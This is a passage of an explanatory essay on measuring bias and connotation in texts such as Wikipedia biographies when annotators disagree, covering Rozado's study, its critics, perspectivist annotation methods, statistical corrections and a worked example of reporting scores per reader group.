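Samir and colleagues acknowledge that connotation is subjective and that readers from different cultures or with different views of a topic may label the same sentence differently. In response, they released all the models they had trained, including those that assign connotation labels, so that others can replicate the results.

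Because the models have been released, anyone can obtain the same labels, look for mistakes in them, or replace some and run the regression again. A study that relies only on a company's model may become impossible to repeat when the company withdraws the model. But releasing the models doesn't show whether other readers would choose the same labels, which is the caveat's concern. A released model will give a sentence the same label in Moscow as in Vancouver, even if most readers in one of those cities would reject that label.

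Readers could disagree about whether the passages that the paper lists as examples of missing positive content are positive. One, from the English article on Ada Colau, a former mayor of Barcelona, says that she opposed an airport expansion, sought fewer cruise ships and advocated less meat in schools. Many environmentalists would read this as praise, but someone who works in Barcelona's tourist industry might not. Another, from the Russian article on Tim Cook, says that he called on Apple's staff to donate to Ukraine and suspended sales in Russia. Russian readers who support the war could easily take this as criticism of him.

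The researchers used the positive labels to find biographies in which one language leaves out an unusually large share of the positive facts. They found 274 LGBT people whose Russian article left out such a share compared with the English one, and 105 for whom the reverse was true. Readers who disagree about how to label the fact about Colau's cruise ships would probably produce somewhat different lists.

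Matched controls don't solve this problem, because some contested subjects appear mainly in biographies of LGBT people. The paper's illustration includes basketball player Brittney Griner's engagement to Cherelle Watson. Most readers in some countries would call this neutral or positive, while readers who disapprove of same-sex marriage may call it negative. A control's engagement to someone of the opposite sex would rarely divide readers, so comparing the two biographies doesn't cancel out the disagreement.

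### Negative content and biased content

A sentence may not be biased even when every reader agrees that it is negative about someone. "A jury convicted the governor of taking bribes" makes the governor look bad, but if it is true, a fair biography would probably have to include it. "The governor's greed finally caught up with him" adds the writer's judgement. A classifier can correctly label both sentences negative, and a bias score will count them equally.

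Contested labels matter for *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado collected paragraphs from the English Wikipedia that mention any of 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and organisations. He then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to label how positively or negatively each paragraph used the term, with an average of about 106 labels per term.

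The averages were somewhat more negative for right-leaning than for left-leaning American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and news organisations. The same was true of Western prime ministers. Rozado found no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

Suppose Wikipedia has 200 paragraphs about each of two senators, all in equally plain language, but a court has convicted one senator and 20 of the paragraphs about that senator mention the conviction. If those 20 would otherwise have been labeled neutral, the conviction lowers the senator's average by 0.10 without any slanted wording. Equal averages don't prove fairness either, because the bias score would be zero if the editors had left out the conviction to protect the senator.

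#### Rozado's caveats

Rozado calls the results "suggestive evidence" of political bias and describes the tendency as mild to moderate. Rozado also notes that some names belong to more than one person. British members of parliament showed no clear pattern, which Rozado suggests could be because British politics may be less polarised than American politics.

Another possible explanation is that conservatives make more negative statements, which Wikipedia then reports. Rozado doubts this, partly because the evidence that conservatives are more prone to negative emotions is disputed. Rozado also told the model to judge how the text used the person's name, not the mood of what the person said. That instruction should help separate a politician's own words from the article's treatment of the politician, but it doesn't separate an accurate report of a scandal from an unfair description of one.

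Rozado tested the method on 24 terms with obvious connotations, such as "prosperity", "corruption" and "Joseph Goebbels", and got the expected results. This shows that the model can recognise extreme cases. But the differences between politicians are much smaller than the difference between Nelson Mandela and Goebbels, and they depend on paragraphs that are harder to label.

#### Replies and competing baselines

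In a review for *The Signpost*, a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, Bayer (2024) takes Rozado's report seriously but questions its interpretation. Bayer notes that Rozado appears not to have compared the model's labels with human ones, and prints the labels for one think tank, the Yankee Institute for Public Policy. The model labelled one paragraph negative, apparently for the statement that a union "has clashed frequently" with the institute. It labelled another paragraph positive, though that one mainly names the institute's new president and lists her other work. Supporters of the institute might well be proud of the clashes, and the paragraph about its president contains hardly any praise for the institute.

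Bayer mainly objects that Rozado takes equal averages for left and right as the standard of neutrality. Wikipedia's policy is to represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence. If those sources are more critical of one party, an article that follows the policy will be too. Bayer compares this to Wikipedia's list of Fields medallists, which is 97% male because the winners are. Bayer also suggests that Rozado may be judging an international encyclopedia by a mostly American standard, since eight of the ten groups of people and organisations are American.

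These are good reasons not to treat the gap as a direct measure of bias, but they don't show that Wikipedia is unbiased. As Bayer acknowledges, conservatives may object that Wikipedia's choice of reliable sources is slanted. If they are right, an article could summarise its sources perfectly and still be unfair. An article could also favour one side through its selection of facts, even if every sentence is true.

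In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) recommend sentiment analysis only in "tightly-controlled settings", because it usually can't distinguish a neutral account of someone's death from negative language about a neutral subject. They suggest comparing an article's wording with that of its cited sources on the same topic. This would be a much better test of wording than comparing all paragraphs about Democrats with all paragraphs about Republicans, though it can't detect bias in the choice of sources.

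The foundation has a stake in how researchers measure Wikipedia's neutrality. UTS's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), written by a long-standing Wikipedia researcher and former adviser to the foundation, objects that a draft of the guidelines told researchers what to study and how to interpret their results. The concern about independence is fair, but the distinction between negative events and negative wording is valid regardless of who makes it.

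When Shroff (2025) asked about bias on Wikipedia for an article in *The Atlantic*, a Wikimedia spokesperson replied that editors "don't write to convince but to explain and inform". This reply describes the editors' aims but doesn't address Rozado's figures. Shroff also spoke to the economist Shane Greenstein, who co-wrote a 2016 study of more than 70,000 articles about American politics. The study found Wikipedia mildly more slanted towards Democratic views than *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, although Wikipedia's articles on immigration leaned the other way. Greenstein said the data did not support a charge of extreme left-leaning bias.

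Comparing Wikipedia with *Britannica*, with the sources Wikipedia cites, or with an ideal of equal averages can give three different measurements of bias, even if nobody disputes the labels. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise researchers to explain why they chose their baseline. They also point out that describing someone as a dictator may be biased in one context and an accurate reflection of reliable sources in another. Supporters and opponents of a ruler may agree that "dictator" is negative and still disagree about whether the description is biased or accurately reflects those sources.

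## Measuring bias when readers disagree

Researchers can decide before a study begins what its labels will mean and whose judgement to record, even though they can't make readers agree about the connotations of "dodged" or "dictator".

### A fixed rule or an open question

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which require every annotator to apply one written view, from descriptive instructions, which ask annotators for their own views.

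In a study of news about mayors, annotators might follow a fixed rule and mark a sentence negative if it describes the mayor's actions with any of 200 listed verbs, including "dodged". This method suits research on wording, such as whether newspapers use those verbs more often for women than for men. Annotators might instead answer an open question, such as "Does this sentence make you think better or worse of the mayor?" This method suits research on readers, such as whether a newspaper's coverage lowers the mayor's standing among people who voted for her.

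A study that uses the rule can't show how anyone reacts to the sentences, and its bias score is only as good as its list of verbs. A study that uses the open question has no correct answers to check the labels against. As Röttger and colleagues point out, disagreement under a rule means somebody misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, so an agreement coefficient is a useful measure of quality. Under an open question, a low coefficient may only mean that people have different opinions.

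In one experiment, 60 annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.20. The other two groups judged whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement was 0.15 in the group given only a short definition and 0.78 in the group given detailed written criteria.

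The short definition evidently didn't get people to apply a shared rule, and they seem to have relied on their own views. Some studies of connotation, such as the New Zealand study of regard, give annotators little more than a short definition. Röttger and colleagues argue that such labels suit neither purpose, because they don't consistently reflect one view or capture a range of views that anyone can interpret.

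Even long guidelines, such as the roughly 300 pages that Facebook's moderators had in 2021, leave cases that annotators have to decide for themselves. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline each label is based on. Someone who thinks "dodged" doesn't belong on the list of negative verbs could then remove the labels based on that entry and recalculate the bias score.

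### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep systematic disagreement between annotators as data rather than remove it as noise. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) describes a weak and a strong version. In weak perspectivism, researchers collect many people's judgements but still reduce them to one label per text. In strong perspectivism, they keep the separate judgements when they train and test a classifier.

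One weak method has at least 12 annotators label each text and keeps the text only if the majority is statistically significant. With 12 annotators and two possible labels, at least ten have to agree, because random answers would produce a split of nine to three or wider about 15% of the time. This prevents one careless vote from deciding a label, but like other exclusion rules, it discards the texts that divide readers most.

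Keeping every judgement doesn't always help. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous texts, which lack information that a reader needs, from polyphonic ones, which allow several valid judgements. "The mayor took the money out of the fund" is ambiguous because it could describe a theft or a routine transfer. The next sentence of the article would probably make clear which, so showing annotators more of the article is better than preserving their guesses. "The mayor refused to back down over the bus lanes" is polyphonic because her supporters and opponents may still disagree however much context they see. Khurana and colleagues examined the experiments in 64 papers and found that researchers have paid little attention to this distinction.

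### Learning from separate labels

The simplest strong method is to publish a table with one row per judgement, giving the sentence, the annotator's code and the label. Anyone can then calculate a bias score for any group of annotators who share a party or an opinion. Researchers need a model only to extend those judgements to sentences that no annotator has read.

Researchers can train a classifier on the distribution of labels. If six of ten annotators call a sentence negative and four call it neutral, the classifier learns to predict 60% negative and 40% neutral. Basile and colleagues describe an easy way to do this with ordinary software, by putting a copy of the sentence in the training data for each label it received. Averaging the predicted probabilities then lets the minority's reading affect the bias score.

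But a distribution doesn't show who gave which label. A 60–40 split may separate the mayor's opponents from her supporters, or it may have nothing to do with politics. To calculate separate bias scores, researchers have to predict how particular people or groups would label a sentence.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams could predict the distribution of annotators' answers or what each annotator answered. It used four datasets, including ones on irony and sarcasm. In one example, someone called Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm as 1, 3, 1 and 2 out of 6, so the distribution to predict was half 1s, a quarter 2s and a quarter 3s.

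*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed a language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels and had it predict that person's other labels. Combining these predictions also gave competitive results for the distribution of labels across annotators, so researchers may not need a separate model for each task.

#### Personal history and demographics

Modelling individual annotators can improve predictions considerably. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used about 35,000 tweets in which 23 trained annotators had marked moral values such as fairness and loyalty. A standard classifier, which gives the same answer for every annotator, predicted their individual labels with an average F1 of 0.626. Adding three numbers per annotator to represent how readily that person chose each label raised this to 0.668. A fuller model of each annotator's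 habits reached 0.728.

But the fuller model did substantially worse than a standard classifier at predicting one combined label per tweet. To predict that label, Ren and colleagues averaged the model's predictions for all 23 annotators, including those who had never labelled similar tweets. A model that has learned how someone labels tweets about one subject may predict poorly how that person would label tweets about another.

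A person's past labels can also predict how they will label other texts much better than their demographic profile can. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained the language model Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators in the United States, covering sentiment, politeness, offensiveness, intimacy and the safety of conversations with AI. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little. Giving it an ID number for each annotator, which let it learn from that person's other labels, improved its predictions much more. Adding the demographic details to the ID number made no substantial difference.

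The small improvement from demographics came mainly from annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, so the profile worked as another identification number. For annotators who were not in the training data, adding a profile to the text was hardly better than using the text alone.

The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details improved predictions, while identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. One team in the 2025 competition also found that information about nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most. Still, researchers shouldn't report labels from a model imitating "a 50-year-old woman with a degree" as that group's reading unless they have checked them against labels from such women.

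### Choosing a panel openly

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose whose judgement a classifier reflects. The user specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as four conservatives, four liberals and four independents. The program draws matching people from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new text and averages the predictions. It does this for 100 randomly drawn juries and reports the median.

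Gordon and colleagues tested the method on comments that annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard classifier's prediction differed from an individual annotator's rating by 0.90 points on average. Information about the groups that annotators belonged to reduced this error to 0.81, and adding their individual habits reduced it to 0.61. The standard classifier's error was also much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). The new model's errors for these groups were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.62.

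Sixteen moderators of online communities then designed panels that had, on average, 2.9 times the original annotators' share of non-white members. The panels' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Part of this difference may come from the better model rather than the choice of people. Gordon and colleagues could have separated the two effects by using their own model to compare the moderators' panels with one that matched the original annotators.

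In a bias study, the panel could match a newspaper's readership. The program can find the smallest change to a panel that would reverse a verdict, and researchers could do the same for a bias score. A score that switches sign when one of 12 members is changed is much more fragile than one that switches only when seven are. But the members' labels are predictions, so researchers would need to check them against real readers' labels, especially on a new topic.

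### Correcting a classifier with a random sample

Design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference are two statistical methods for removing the distortion that a classifier's mistakes cause in a bias score. Both use a random sample of sentences that people have labelled by hand. For a simple average, the correction is:

corrected average = classifier's average over all sentences + average of (human label − classifier label) in the sample

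Suppose a classifier labels 50,000 sentences about a party, and its labels average −0.12. In a random sample of 500 of those sentences, human labels average 0.05 higher than the classifier's. Adding this difference gives a corrected average of −0.07.

The correction works on average even if the classifier is poor, but a better classifier makes the result more precise. If the differences between human and classifier labels have a standard deviation of 0.5, the corrected average has a standard error of about 0.022. If the 500 human labels were used alone and had a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error would be about 0.031.

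The basic form of prediction-powered inference assumes that every sentence had the same chance of being in the sample. Design-based supervised learning allows different chances, as long as the researchers know them. They can therefore check more of the sentences that the classifier labelled negative, which is useful when negative labels are rare. Each sampled sentence then gets a corrected label:

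corrected label = classifier label + (human label − classifier label) / probability of selection

Sentences outside the sample keep the classifier's label. Researchers can average the results or use them in a regression. With either method, annotators shouldn't see the classifier's label before giving their own, because they may follow it and make the correction too small.

These methods remove error relative to the chosen human labels, but researchers still have to choose whose labels to use. If another group of readers labelled the same 500 sentences 0.06 lower than the classifier on average, the corrected average would be −0.18 instead of −0.07. Each figure would be a sound estimate of how that group would label the whole collection. The methods are therefore a good way to calculate a separate score for each group without having any group read 50,000 sentences.

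### More checkable questions

Researchers can also reduce disagreement by dividing "Is this sentence negative about the person?" into narrower questions. For a biography, annotators might answer yes or no to these:

- Does the sentence report that a court convicted the person of a crime?
- Does it mention a prize or an honour?
- Does it quote or summarise somebody else's criticism of the person?
- Does the article criticise the person in its own words?

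A politician's admirers and opponents should agree on whether a sentence reports his conviction. They may still disagree about whether the article criticises him in its own words, but they no longer have to decide whether a conviction or a quoted insult makes the sentence negative. If 4% of sentences about one group mention convictions, compared with 1% for another group, researchers can compare these figures with court records before calling the difference bias.

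Explicit criteria can also fail, and *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find out where. The study used sentences from commercial documents that give reasons for buying something. Experts had divided the reasons into three categories, including obligation and safety, and written three yes-or-no criteria for each category. Rair and colleagues measured agreement on a criterion only for sentences to which at least some annotators thought it applied. Including the other sentences would make a rare criterion look reliable merely because annotators agree that it usually doesn't apply.

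Most of the instability came from a few of the nine criteria. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted at least one category fitted more than one, although the experts had intended to give each sentence only one. The experts also tended to disagree where criteria were unstable or overlapped. Some of their disagreement may therefore have come from having to choose between two suitable labels.

Connotation labels are probably hard to combine into a single bias score because readers can disagree about how much each one should count. For example, a sentence may report a minister's criminal conviction and also quote a colleague's praise. Separate questions let annotators record both, but to produce a single score, researchers have to decide how much the conviction counts against the praise. It is therefore safer to report the answers to each question separately, and to publish the weights if a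 study combines them.

### Objections to separate scores

Giving each group its own score can make the group look more uniform than it is. In Shen and Rosé's study of Reddit posts, people with the same politics disagreed almost as often as people chosen from the whole sample. Researchers can address this by publishing both the average score for each group and how much scores vary within it.

Researchers can also group annotators who gave similar labels, as in a hate speech experiment that Basile and colleagues describe. But groups formed this way will differ on those labels even if all the variation is random, so researchers should form the groups using half of the sentences and compare them on the other half.

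#### Small panels

Röttger and colleagues say that representing a population's views on a single text takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. They mention one study that had 641 annotators but only 15 texts. Most bias studies could never afford that many annotators for every sentence.

A bias score requires fewer labels per sentence because it is an average over many sentences. The number of people who take part matters more. Suppose personal bias scores within one group have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the researchers can afford 6,000 labels from that group. If five people label 1,200 sentences each, the choice of people alone gives the group's score a standard error of about 0.07. If 200 people label 30 sentences each, this falls to about 0.01.

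Statistical models can help when each person labels only a few sentences. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, finds that many models use partial pooling, which combines information about one annotator with information about the rest. This makes estimates more stable, but it can make unusual readers look more typical than they are.

#### Prejudiced readings

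Some people give a sentence a negative label because they are prejudiced. In one experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as more offensive, though the association fell just short of statistical significance. Conservative annotators also rated these posts as more offensive. Publishing a separate score for prejudiced readers might seem to give prejudice the same standing as other views.

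Researchers can record a reading without endorsing it. If an encyclopedia biography mentions a man's husband, some readers will think the sentence makes him look bad. Researchers can report this without concluding that the encyclopedia should leave out the marriage. A majority vote still counts the labels of prejudiced annotators, and it makes their influence harder to see.

The objection is stronger when labels lead directly to decisions, such as which comments a website removes. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a panel of racist jurors would produce a racist classifier, and they recommend publishing the composition of any panel used. For such decisions, a written rule that people can challenge may be better than a survey of readers.

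#### No single answer

A study that reports separate scores for different readers may not settle whether a text is biased. An editor who has to approve or rewrite an article can't act on three conflicting labels, and needs a rule or a chosen panel to resolve them. For a researcher, "it depends on the reader" can be the correct answer, because careful annotators can disagree about a sentence without any of them being wrong.

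Anyone who dislikes a finding could keep dividing the readers into groups until some small group's score contradicts it. So researchers should choose the groups before they see the labels, and make each group large enough for its score to be reliable.

Results can also change direction for reasons unrelated to reader groups. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) had students score the answers that 299 people in Ecuador and Peru gave to questions about COVID-19. Overall, city residents averaged 0.70 out of 1 and rural residents averaged 0.64. The gap was larger on questions where the students agreed most. Rural residents did better on questions with medium agreement, and there was no clear difference on those with low agreement.

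Differences between annotators explained only 1.1% of the variation in scores, while differences between questions explained 33.7%, so the reversal probably has little to do with who gave the scores. Rural residents may simply have known more about some of the topics. Kellert and colleagues conclude that strong perspectivism is statistically necessary for such tasks, but their figures better support the simpler precaution of checking whether a result is the same for texts with high and low agreement.

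### A procedure for reporting results

A bias study can make its dependence on readers visible in four steps:

1. Name the readers whose judgement the labels should represent.
2. Publish every annotator's labels.
3. Recalculate the bias score for each group of readers.
4. State whether its sign is the same for all of them.

Evidence from image labelling suggests that the third step can change a finding. Sirotkina describes a 2026 study by Webb Williams and colleagues in which regression results about protest mobilisation depended on whether Democrats or Republicans, or men or women, had labelled the images.

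Suppose researchers want to know whether two online encyclopedias, North and South, present trade union leaders less favourably than company founders. Their target readers are British adults who use online encyclopedias. Views on unions are likely to affect the labels, so the researchers recruit 60 people who approve of unions, 60 who disapprove and 60 with no strong view. They ask about these views in a separate survey a week before the labelling, so that the question doesn't influence the labels.

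The researchers draw 600 random sentences about union leaders and 600 about founders from each encyclopedia, 2,400 in total. Each annotator reads 120 sentences and labels whether each one makes the subject look good, bad or neither, so every sentence gets three labels from each group. They publish all 21,600 labels, each with the annotator's anonymous code and view of unions. They leave out age, occupation and home town because a rare combination could identify somebody.

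The table shows the average label for union leaders minus the average for founders. Each score has a 95% interval of about 0.05 either way.

| Readers' view of unions | North | South | North minus South |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | −0.06 | +0.08 | −0.14 |
| no strong view | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| disapprove | −0.22 | −0.12 | −0.10 |

North's score is negative for all three groups, and no interval includes zero, so the researchers can report that North presents union leaders less favourably than founders to each group. They should give the range from −0.06 to −0.22 instead of a single figure, because the size of the difference depends heavily on the reader.

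South's score has no consistent sign. Weighting the three groups equally would give −0.02, but recruiting twice as many people who approve of unions would give +0.01. Neither figure would describe South well, so the researchers should report all three scores and say that the direction depends on the reader's view of unions.

The three groups of readers agree more on the comparison between the encyclopedias than on the scores for either one. All three find North less favourable to union leaders, relative to founders, than South, and by similar amounts. This is possible because a reader's view of unions affects the labels for both encyclopedias in much the same way. The researchers could then ask narrower questions to find out why the encyclopedias differ, such as whether North mentions more arrests or quotes more criticism from employers.
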